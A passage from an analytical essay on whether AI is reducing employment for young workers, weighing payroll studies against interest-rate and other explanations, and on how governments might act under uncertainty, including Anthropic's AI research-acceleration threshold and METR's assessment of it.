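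Employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so these records show no general loss of jobs to AI. But the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths, while it grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

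This comparison would mislead if exposed young workers happened to work at companies that were struggling for other reasons, so the researchers also compared occupations within each firm. If a bank cuts its young staff by 10 per cent in jobs with little exposure and by 20 per cent in exposed jobs, they attribute 10 points of the larger cut to the bank's own troubles and link only the remaining 10 points to AI exposure.

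Earlier versions of the study led with this within-firm estimate, which was 13 per cent on data to July 2025 and 16 per cent in the November 2025 version. The 19 per cent in the current version comes from the simpler comparison, so it is not directly comparable with those figures. The simpler measure did grow, from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026, but the within-firm estimate became less certain. The table gives the within-firm estimate in log points, which are close to per cent at this size.

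| Workers aged 22–25, within firms | First version, August 2025 | Same sample rules, data to June 2026 | Looser sample rules, data to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth of occupations | −11.7 | −5.3 | −6.8 |
| Next most exposed fifth | −10.5 | −12.8 | −11.3 |

Under the original rules, the estimate for the most exposed fifth has more than halved, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about a quarter of the time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report this in their last appendix and link it to improvements in how they match job titles to occupations. All the other estimates are statistically distinguishable from zero. But if AI were the cause, the most exposed occupations should have lost the most young workers, and within firms they did not.

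### Does the finding hold for the whole country?

So far this evidence concerns the first of the five judgements, the fact. ADP's clients are larger than the average employer and have more people in exposed occupations. The researchers checked their results against the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP records but by 2.2 points in the survey, and the margin of error for the survey figure includes zero.

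The two sources give similar results in professional services, information and finance, where the gap is 23.1 points in the payroll records and 21.3 in the survey. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed occupations gaining 24.5 points relative to the others, though a change in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses may account for some of this. The finding is therefore solid for white-collar industries but doubtful for the economy as a whole.

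Government employment records show a similar pattern. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) scored each combination of industry and state for exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, Tucker finds that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, mainly because employers hired fewer of them.

In *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, a Dallas Federal Reserve study, Atkinson and Yamco calculated how much such losses could have raised national unemployment. Among people aged 20 to 24, the share working in the third of occupations most exposed to AI fell from 16.4 per cent in November 2022 to 15.5 per cent in September 2025. This group makes up about 9 per cent of the labour force, so if every lost job had added one unemployed person, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.09 × 0.9 =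 0.08 percentage points.

An effect this small can be real and still not appear in national totals, so it is unsurprising that the Yale Budget Lab found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment in an analysis dated 14 October 2026 (EconoTimes, *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, 2026). The lab's result is good evidence against mass displacement but weak evidence against the Stanford finding, which concerns fewer than a tenth of the workers in the sample.

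Evidence on new graduates is mixed. In an article carried by Ohio State University (2026), Brynjolfsson predicted that the effect would be "quite a bit more noticeable" by spring 2026. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when a new class looks for work. The rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly faster than among older graduates or young people without degrees. When they also counted graduates who wanted a job but had not started looking, the rate was nearly two points higher, but they still found no significant increase.

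But a rate for all graduates combines people who studied computing with people who studied nursing, and it counts a computing graduate who takes a job in a shop as employed. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) avoids both problems by scoring each degree subject by the average exposure of the occupations its recent graduates used to enter, much as the China shock studies scored places by their industries. According to the Census Bureau's summary, graduates in the most exposed subjects now start with employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 per cent lower, partly because they move into sectors that pay less. Brynjolfsson's forecast therefore looks right for the exposed occupations and subjects, but wrong for graduate unemployment as a whole.

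### Interest rates and an ageing workforce

Two Google economists, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), gave the main reply on the cause in *Looking for the Ladder*. They accepted that young workers were struggling but blamed the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises, which began in March 2022 and were the steepest in forty years. In a database of 238 million job advertisements, they found that postings for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of that year, starting months before ChatGPT's release at the end of it.

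They also thought companies could not have reacted so fast. Nearly half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. Businesses could not build ChatGPT into their own software until March 2023, and the version with data protection for companies came out that August. At the end of 2023, fewer than 10 per cent of large firms planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

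Exposure scores and sensitivity to interest rates may also overlap. About 38 per cent of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance, and professional and technical services, compared with less than 2 per cent in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet regard these industries as the most sensitive to interest rates. The payroll records and the national survey also agree in these industries, so interest rates are most plausible as a rival cause where the fact is best established.

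An example from their essay shows how a general hiring freeze can appear to single out the young. Imagine a profession with 100 workers of each age from 22 to 65. For one year nobody hires and nobody loses a job. Everyone is then a year older, so there are no workers aged 22 and still 100 each aged 23, 24 and 25. The 22–25 group has shrunk by a quarter, from 400 to 300. The 26–30 group still has 500, because last year's 25-year-olds have replaced those who turned 31.

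The example shows why a fall in hiring appears first among the young, but not what caused the fall, since a freeze caused by AI would have the same effect on the numbers. If the profession goes back to hiring 100 people aged 22 each year after the freeze, the missing year group becomes 23, then 24, then 25, and the young group stays a quarter short for three more years before it recovers. A single freeze in 2022 would therefore produce a gap that stayed level, but the gap in the payroll records has kept widening, so something must still have been holding hiring down in 2025 and 2026.

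Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in February with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They used estimates by Gregor Zens and colleagues of how strongly each occupation's employment responds to interest rates, and found that AI-exposed occupations were on average less sensitive. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. When they split occupations into a more sensitive and a less sensitive half, young workers did worst in the most exposed jobs in both halves. Iscenko and Curto Millet had cited the same research for the opposite conclusion, because it found that rate changes hit workers with easily automated tasks hardest. The estimates use data from before 2020, when the tasks that machines could easily do were not the ones language models do now.

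This answer is only moderately strong. In the August 2026 version, allowing for interest rates barely changes the young workers' loss in the most exposed fifth, from 17.9 to 17.8 points. This could be because rates didn't matter or because the measure of their effect is poor. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues acknowledge that the measure mainly reflects goods production and may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected office work.

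They largely conceded the point about timing. When they compared occupations within firms, the decline became significant only in 2024, and they accepted that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. The later date makes AI a more believable cause, because by 2024 companies had tools they lacked in early 2023. But it also means that the steep fall immediately after ChatGPT's release, which had made the first version so striking, no longer supports the claim that AI reduced jobs.

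Tucker gives the only estimate of the effect of interest rates, which may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment to mid-2025 but do not seem to explain the rapid drop in hiring where exposure to AI was highest. However, that drop is also hard to attribute to AI, because by Tucker's dates it began immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have been using it.

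### Other possible causes

Adjusting for education weakens the Stanford result more than adjusting for interest rates does. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the loss in the most exposed fifth, from 18 to 9 points. In a second sample, the loss drops from 19 to 6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect, because language models are best at the kind of knowledge that people learn from books and courses. But if graduates' jobs weakened for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the adjusted figures are the better estimates.

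The pandemic also complicates the starting point. Exposed occupations boomed in 2020, when office staff could work from home, and their lead over the least exposed occupations grew by 13 points. That lead has since fallen by 30 points. About 13 of those points reversed the boom, and the other 17 took exposed occupations below their relative position in 2018 and 2019. If the fall had been only a return to normal, it would have ended in late 2022.

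Remote work may have made companies less willing to train beginners. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found in online professional profiles and job advertisements that AI exposure no longer predicted a fall in junior hiring once they controlled for remote work. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues ran the same calculation on the ADP records and found the opposite, that AI exposure still had an effect and remote work did not. Because the same calculation gave opposite results on two large datasets, neither result deserves much confidence.

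Weak demand for labour is the explanation closest to the one that prevailed in the 1960s. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) relates young people's employment to five factors in each state and month. Between April 2023 and December 2025, the unemployment rate among people aged 18 to 24 rose by 3.5 percentage points. In the paper's estimates, fewer job openings accounted for most of the rise, and growing demand for AI skills accounted for about a third.

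The study calls the first part the business cycle, but falling openings could be an effect of AI, because a company that uses AI in place of a junior worker also advertises one job fewer. Its AI factor measures demand for AI skills in job advertisements, not whether firms use AI to do the work. The model also implies that the decline of manufacturing cut unemployment among recent graduates by 1.6 points, which is hard to believe.

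The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is probably not the main reason for rising youth unemployment, because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. Federal Reserve researchers quoted by The Daily Upside add that youth unemployment began rising before AI spread widely. Both are strong arguments against AI as the general cause of young people's difficulties, but they leave room for an additional effect in particular occupations, which is all that the Stanford study claims to find.

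The supply of applicants could also change. Fortune (2026) reported Goldman Sachs's view that students are leaving degree subjects exposed to AI faster than they responded to past shifts in the job market. The Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* found no such movement. If Goldman is right, future falls in young employment in these occupations will partly reflect students' fear of AI rather than its actual effect on jobs.

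Studies outside the United States help most when they observe who uses AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked AI use to Danish employment records, covering 25,000 employees and 7,000 firms in 2023 and 2024 according to Digital Applied (2026). Iscenko and Curto Millet report that the study found no effect on pay or hours, and that young people's employment fell but not because of AI. This is the most direct evidence against AI as the cause, but the data stop at about the time the within-firm decline in America begins.

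In a comment under the web version of Iscenko and Curto Millet's essay, a researcher who had worked on a British study reported a contrary result. Within the same firm, hiring was lower in jobs more exposed to AI. The commenter argued that this ruled out interest rates as the cause, because rates affect whole firms. But it doesn't rule them out, since a firm facing higher borrowing costs may cancel new software projects and keep its cleaners.

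On present evidence, AI probably caused little of the decline in jobs for young workers in 2022 and 2023. It may have caused a good deal more of the decline since 2024, but nobody has separated its effect from those of other causes.

### Hiring, layoffs and pay

Studies agree more on how young workers' employment fell in exposed occupations than on why. In the ADP records, the rate at which these workers leave or lose their jobs has fallen since 2022, at least as much as for other young workers, but employers have hired fewer of them. The Dallas study, using different data, also found no rise in layoffs and fewer young people moving directly from outside the workforce into a job. If AI is responsible, it has led employers to leave posts unfilled, much as American manufacturers shrank by not replacing workers who retired.

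Anthropic publishes an index that sorts conversations with its AI model, Claude, by task and by whether the model does the task or helps a person do it. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 10 per cent more for each additional standard deviation (a typical step between occupations) of use in which the model does the task. Use in which the model helps a person was associated with no fall for young workers and a small rise for workers over 40.

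Interest rates and remote work don't obviously explain this pattern, so it is the study's best argument that AI is reducing jobs for young workers. But the conversations the study relies on come from one company's product, and Claude itself classifies them.

Some firms are replacing labour with AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) found that the businesses most exposed to AI cut labour spending by a dollar for every 3 cents they spent on AI. Its author points out that total demand for workers could still rise if other jobs grew faster, so the local effect may again differ from the national one.

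Pay is the least settled part of the dispute. The Stanford team found little difference in base pay between exposed and other jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, used Anthropic's index for 321 occupations and found no loss of jobs but real wage growth 6.7 per cent lower where AI use was high. Both papers found that total employment has held up. Their results on pay may differ partly because the Stanford team's ADP figures leave out bonuses, overtime and commissions.

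### Who is making the diagnosis

The heads of AI companies disagree about whether AI will reduce jobs. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Fairlie and Wu quote Sam Altman of OpenAI saying he expected more displacement by now than there has been. They also quote Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, calling talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". All three have a financial interest in AI, but that interest can favor either position, because a warning about lost jobs also advertises how capable the product is.

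Economists inside the AI companies have mostly found small effects. According to Digital Applied, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic found no detectable rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, which is surprising given their chief executive's forecast but does not contradict it. Iscenko and Curto Millet's employer would also benefit if people blamed the Federal Reserve. But their argument rests on job advertisements with known dates, which others can check, and the Stanford team adopted their suggestion to test for the effect of interest rates. The Stanford team also has company ties, since ADP supports its laboratory and may review the paper to protect confidential information.

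Even the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with long-standing links to American unions, doubts that AI explains the weak job market.

Companies that announce layoffs are the least reliable source on whether AI caused them. An executive who credits AI can tell investors that the firm is becoming more efficient, which sounds better than admitting that sales are weak or that the firm hired too many people. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, quoted by Fairlie and Wu, has called AI a scapegoat, saying that until December 2025 it was not good enough to do the jobs that firms were cutting. He invests in AI companies, so his opinion is weak evidence. But layoffs have not risen generally in occupations exposed to AI, as they should have if it were widely replacing existing staff, and this partly supports him. However, the Stanford paper cites suggestive evidence from California that graduates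 in exposed jobs have been laid off at higher rates.

People can also overlook AI's effect on jobs when it leads companies to hire fewer people. A company that decides not to hire a junior has no layoff to announce, and personnel executives cited by SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, say that AI's effects are clearer in merged roles and avoided hiring. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, in which about 3 per cent, or roughly forty people, said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. But an applicant who never got an interview has no job to report losing and usually doesn't know why they were turned down.

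Researchers can't use the payroll data to check whether a particular company is telling the truth, because ADP removes firms' names before sharing the records. So the size of the error in either direction is unknown.

### What would separate the explanations

Measurement is far better than it was in any of the earlier cases. The August 2026 paper uses payroll data from that June, and its authors update the main results every month. They can also see what people ask an AI system to do, while nobody in 1812 had a record of which stockings were made on which frame.

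A comparison group is harder to find, however. Threshing machines and Chinese imports affected some places much more than others, so researchers could compare them. ChatGPT became available across the United States on one day, a few months after interest rates began to rise across the country. Researchers therefore have to compare occupations, and those with high exposure scores also have more graduates, more remote work and more employers in finance and technology.

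Certain observations would still favour one explanation over the other.

| Observation | If interest rates and weak demand are the cause | If AI is the cause | Known so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring recovers across the economy | Exposed young workers recover with everyone else | They stay behind | The gap was still widening in June 2026 |
| Similar firms in one industry adopt AI at different times | They hire juniors at similar rates | Early adopters cut junior hiring first | No difference in Denmark to 2024 |
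| A country adopts AI without a sharp rise in interest rates | No gap opens | A gap opens | Untested here; Japan, which kept its rate at or below zero until March 2024, is a candidate |
| People in an occupation start letting AI do tasks it used to help with | Hiring does not change | Hiring falls soon afterwards | Only comparisons between occupations, not over time |

Companies choose whether to adopt AI, so comparing adopters with other firms can mislead, even though it looks like the most direct test. A shortage of money may lead one firm to buy AI tools and stop hiring, while fast growth may lead another to buy the tools and hire more people.

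The labour market may have started to recover, and a recovery would be a natural experiment for testing the two explanations, as the tax cut of 1964 was. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, saw mounting evidence that the American labour market was regaining momentum. A month later, in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (10/22)*, Berger found the figures weaker than in September but still better than in the summer.

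The recovery also bears on how long the trouble will last, the question the two sides have said least about. The trouble should pass if high interest rates caused it, but it may last or spread if AI did. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) says its researchers do not know which is the cause. Young people need help in either case. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* notes that a degree no longer protects young workers as it used to, whatever the reason.

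A test based on the recovery should use hiring rates rather than the number of young people employed. As the ageing example shows, that number stays low for years after hiring returns to normal, so a headcount taken in 2027 could make a temporary slump look like a permanent loss to AI.

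## Governing AI before its effects are understood

A government that wants to remove the cause of young people's trouble finding work, and not only relieve it, has to decide what the cause is, perhaps long before economists agree. If the earlier disputes are a guide, a minister working on youth employment in 2026 should plan for economists to still disagree in 2036.

### Acting, helping or waiting

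Suppose a government has one budget to address a problem that it suspects either AI or high interest rates caused. Using invented numbers, a remedy aimed at AI produces a benefit of 100 if AI is the cause and nothing if it isn't. Help that works whatever the cause, such as a subsidy for every first job, produces 70. The government can also wait until it learns the cause and then apply the right remedy, but it loses 10 for each year it waits. All three choices cost the same.

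If p is the government's confidence that AI is the cause, the targeted remedy gains 100 × p on average, which is more than 70 only when p is above 70 per cent. Waiting t years for the answer gains 100 − 10t, which is more than 70 only if the answer comes within three years. A government that is already 90 per cent sure should wait only if the answer will come within a year.

Waiting looks even worse if the government can change course. Suppose the right remedy yields gains of 10 a year for ten years and general help yields 7 a year. A government that provides general help for t years and then switches to the right remedy gains 7t + 10 × (10 − t) = 100 − 3t.

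| Years until the cause is known | Wait, then act | General help throughout | General help, then switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 70 | 97 |
| 3 | 70 | 70 | 91 |
| 5 | 50 | 70 | 85 |
| 10 | 0 | 70 | 70 |

In every row, helping while researchers work does better than waiting for their results. The 70 per cent rule also still holds, because a government that starts with the targeted remedy and drops it if it proves wrong gains 100 − 10t × (1 − p), which is more than 100 − 3t only when p is above 70 per cent. Both results assume that switching costs nothing and that the help doesn't make the answer harder to find. A subsidy that starts everywhere on the same day could make it harder, because nobody could separate the subsidy's effect from a recovery in hiring. Starting in some states first would let researchers compare them with the rest.

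The main worry is that p may be wrong. In 2000, most trade economists would probably have been well over 70 per cent confident that imports had done little harm, so a Congress that followed the rule would have ignored the furniture towns.

### Proving that trade cost the job

For sixty years, the United States ran a programme called Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helped workers only if trade had cost them their jobs. Congress created it in 1962 to make tariff cuts easier to accept. Workers had to show that a tariff cut was the major cause of a rise in imports, and that those imports were the major cause of their layoff. The Tariff Commission, which judged the claims, approved none until late 1969.

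Congress relaxed the test in 1974. Imports now had to have "contributed importantly" to the layoff, which the law defined as being an important cause but not necessarily the most important one. Three workers, a union or an employer could petition, and if the Labor Department agreed, it paid for retraining and for extra months of unemployment benefit while the workers trained.

Even the looser test left out many people whom trade had hurt. A waiter in a furniture town who lost his job when the factory's workers stopped eating out had no claim. A factory worker whose employer replaced him with a machine to keep up with Chinese competitors had a doubtful claim. In the areas exposed to Chinese imports, disability benefits rose far more than payments from this programme.

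Evaluators disagree about whether the programme helped its participants. Mathematica, a research company, compared participants with similar laid-off workers in a study for the Labor Department published in 2012. Participants earned less while they trained and were still not earning more than the others four years later. Mathematica estimated the net cost to society at about $54,000 per participant. Benjamin Hyman, an economist, found in 2018 that workers whose petitions succeeded earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers whose petitions failed, though the yearly gain had faded by the end of that period.

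Hyman's result is better evidence of cause than Mathematica's, because the people who chose to join may have had worse prospects in ways that Mathematica could not see. Hyman relied on petitions going to investigators more or less by chance, and on some investigators approving many more than others. His method works only because officials reading similar files disagreed about whether trade was to blame, so the finding in borderline cases depended partly on which investigator got the petition.

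The programme's legal authority expired on 1 July 2022, and the Labor Department stopped certifying new groups of workers. Members of Congress had mostly been arguing over whether to tie renewal to new trade-negotiating powers for the president, and neither evaluation caused the lapse.

Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who take a worse job after a layoff. Congress added a version to the programme in 2002 for workers aged 50 and over. It paid half the difference between the old wage and the new one, up to $10,000 over two years, if the new job paid less than $50,000. Few eligible workers claimed it. But Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit and found that those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in total, and that the scheme paid for itself.

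These workers still needed the Labor Department to certify that they had lost their jobs because of trade, though the payment formula doesn't depend on the cause. In the 1990s, Canada tested a supplement for laid-off workers in general, and the offer raised full-time employment by only about four percentage points. General help also reaches people who would have managed without it, so a real scheme might gain less than the 70 in the example.

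Neither scheme fits the current complaint, which is mostly about hiring. A graduate who never got a first job has no layoff to trace to a cause and no previous wage to insure. Help that doesn't depend on the cause would have to be available to anyone young and out of work, as a subsidy for first jobs is.

### How much evidence is enough

The International AI Safety Report, which a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on limited evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for better evidence, a sudden jump in AI's abilities may leave them unprepared, or it may be too late to reduce the risk.

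Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Science* later that year that AI policy should be based on evidence and should help produce more of it. They wanted governments to encourage testing of models before release, make companies disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect outside researchers who test the models.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned the same year, in "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy", that demanding evidence can be a way to avoid acting. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s used such demands to delay regulation. Too high a standard of evidence also leads regulators to systematically neglect new or rare harms, because these leave little data. Casper and his colleagues listed fifteen things that regulators could require to learn more, and argued that these should come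 first.

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest, since both propose rules that would make companies disclose more. They still disagree about who has to prove what before a government restricts anything, and neither provides a number like p that would settle the question.

The case for waiting is that a law written now may be designed for the wrong technology, that large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, and that laws are hard to repeal. Waiting has official support in Washington. *Navigating Workplace AI When Federal, State Policies Clash* (2026), a guide for employers from the law firm Foley & Lardner, describes a White House order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national framework for regulating AI.

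Advocates of waiting also have a good objection that a wrong remedy can do lasting harm, whereas the decision example assumes that it only fails to help. Low interest rates probably fed the inflation of the 1970s, and the tariffs of 2018 reduced farm employment. If a government taxed AI when interest rates were to blame, it might drive investment abroad, as Ricardo feared with machinery.

If a wrong remedy loses L, the targeted remedy has an expected gain of 100p − L × (1 − p), and it beats general help only when p is above (70 + L) ÷ (100 + L). A loss of 50 raises the required confidence from 70 to 80 per cent, and a loss of 200 raises it to 90. So the objection is strong against targeted remedies. It is weaker against general help, which does not depend on a diagnosis, and weaker still against rules that only collect information, provided people can know the information requested.

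### Bills to count AI layoffs

American legislators have mostly proposed collecting information and paying for training. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on AI and work introduced between March 2025 and March 2026. It questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, and whether training programs could grow fast enough if the effects came quickly.

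The best-known bill is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced on 5 November 2025 and which went to the Senate's labour committee (U.S. Congress, 2025). According to Warner's summary (2025), large companies and federal agencies would report AI's effects on their jobs to the Labor Department every quarter, and the department would publish the results. They would count layoffs "largely due to AI" and report within 30 days of the quarter's end (CIO Dive).

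Three House members introduced a bill of the same name on 19 June 2026, according to Congressman Steven Horsford's *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026). As of 4 May 2026, the law firm Steptoe (2026), which tracks selected federal bills on AI, listed only one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. Any bill that has not passed both houses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

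The wording "largely due to AI" requires the same difficult judgement about cause as Trade Adjustment Assistance, and leaves it to the employer. Executives who blame AI for layoffs because it makes them look better could do the same on an official form, and those who fear bad publicity could leave AI out. The count would also miss cases where companies avoided hiring because of AI.

Employers could report facts they know much better than causes, such as how many people they hired each quarter by age and occupation, and when they began using AI for particular tasks. Researchers could then compare hiring at early and late adopters without asking any company why it had stopped hiring, though the comparison would be an imperfect test.

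### Triggers agreed in advance

A trigger is a rule, set in advance, that a particular measurement will lead to a particular response. American unemployment insurance has had one since 1970. Under the present rule, people in a state can draw up to 13 more weeks of benefit when unemployment among its insured workers reaches 5 per cent and is at least a fifth higher than in the same period of the previous two years. The extra weeks become available without anyone having to prove why unemployment rose.

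A trigger also makes people state what evidence will count before they know whom it will favour, as American economists did informally before the tax cut of 1964. But the trigger has to be based on the right measure. The insured unemployment rate leaves out people who have never had a job, so a trigger meant for young workers would have to use hiring. Detection lag is also a problem, because a threshold high enough to avoid false alarms delays the response.

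Some AI companies have written triggers for themselves. One in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically. The second condition requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without that help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend will lead to still faster progress.

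Anthropic gives an example of doubling the growth rate. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective computing grows by a factor of 9. At twice that rate, two years of growth happen in one, so effective computing grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

The rule includes most parts of a diagnosis: a fact (the doubling), a cause (automation, rather than more staff or computers), a counterfactual (progress without AI's help) and a duration. It requires much weaker proof of cause than Trade Adjustment Assistance did. Congress first required proof of the major cause and later of an important one, whereas Anthropic requires only that automation plausibly played a substantial role. That is sensible for an early warning, since a strict test would have delayed the response, as it delayed help for workers in the 1960s.

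### The disputed doubling at Anthropic

In 2026 METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined whether this acceleration was under way. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

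METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published measurement uses an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

| METR's estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement | about 2 | 1.3 to 3 would not surprise METR |
| Benchmark index, Anthropic's models | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) |
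| The same, with other choices of method | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same index, all developers' models | 1.4 | – |

The lower figure for all developers may mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could be read as showing one jump and no lasting change of pace. That reading is hard to defend once the internal models are included. Several well-informed outsiders had expected a much smaller speed-up, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had forecast 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

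AI's share of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. METR guessed that perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration came from AI, and thought that other factors had probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would now be 1.2. The actual pace is then 1.67 times what it would be without AI (2 ÷ 1.2), which falls short of the doubling required by a strict reading of Anthropic's rule. If the pace has tripled, the pace without AI would be 1.4 and the ratio 2.14, which meets the rule. METR's range therefore includes some paces that meet the rule and some that don't.

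Outsiders cannot do much better than this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, that the material "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a fair reason, and METR stated openly that its conclusions depended on the redacted material. METR also reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the argument. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concludes from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Yet Cotra notes that METR's reasons for naming AI as the main cause were redacted.

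Carlyle complained in 1840 that nobody had the wage figures. In this dispute the figures exist, but most of the public has to rely on the few people who have seen them.

Anthropic's public statements have needed correcting before. METR (2026) found in May that the company's February report on the risk from automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In August the company told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic called a speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they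 might already have crossed the threshold.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the versions of that document. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened in the past. In the 10 November version, it based the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

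A trigger that a forecast can set off avoids the detection lag, since a company that waits for benchmark results is judging research it has already finished, but it depends on the forecaster. Greenspan expected faster productivity growth from 1992 and was wrong until about 1996, but his colleagues could examine his reasons. METR says it could not disclose forecasts for future models, and Anthropic has not said how much acceleration it expects or when. Anthropic's motives don't help an outsider decide whether to believe its forecast either, because a warning in a prospectus protects a company from lawsuits, while fast progress attracts investors.

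Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to less than the word "threshold" suggests. Its plans include ambitious security research, complete logs of its AI development that AI would search for threats, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports reviewed by outsiders. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", since a company that stopped alone might leave the field to less careful rivals. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes principles for legislation that would apply to every developer.

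### Harm that is fast or cannot be undone

The historical cases concern economic harm that built up over years or decades. Much of it was permanent for the people affected, but a government that understood it late could still have compensated them. A government can't compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic in the same way, and it can't recall an AI model once someone has stolen a copy.

The speed may differ as well. Cotra estimates how much more productive Anthropic's researchers must become for its progress to double. A model's abilities depend on computing power and on better methods, so if computing power grows as before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the total rate of progress. Research on methods requires both labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must become four to nine times as productive, the square of the improvement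 in methods. Cotra's rough guess is that the figure is now ten, because easy discoveries run out. If that gain feeds the next generation of models, a simple extrapolation reaches systems far beyond human ability within a year. Such extrapolations often fail, and a shortage of computers for experiments could slow the process. But if this one held, a dispute that took even five years to settle would be settled too late to help a government.

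In the decision example, the better choice depends heavily on the size of such risks. Suppose each year of waiting also carries a 5 per cent chance of a disaster that costs 1,000, and that a general precaution worth 70 would remove that chance. Waiting then costs 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 60 a year, and it wins only if the answer comes within six months. If the chance is 0.05 per cent, waiting costs 10.5 a year and wins if the answer comes within 2.9 years, almost the same as before. People who disagree about regulating AI are often disagreeing about a probability of this kind. Past transitions can't supply it, because a society destroyed by such a disaster would have left no historians to record it.

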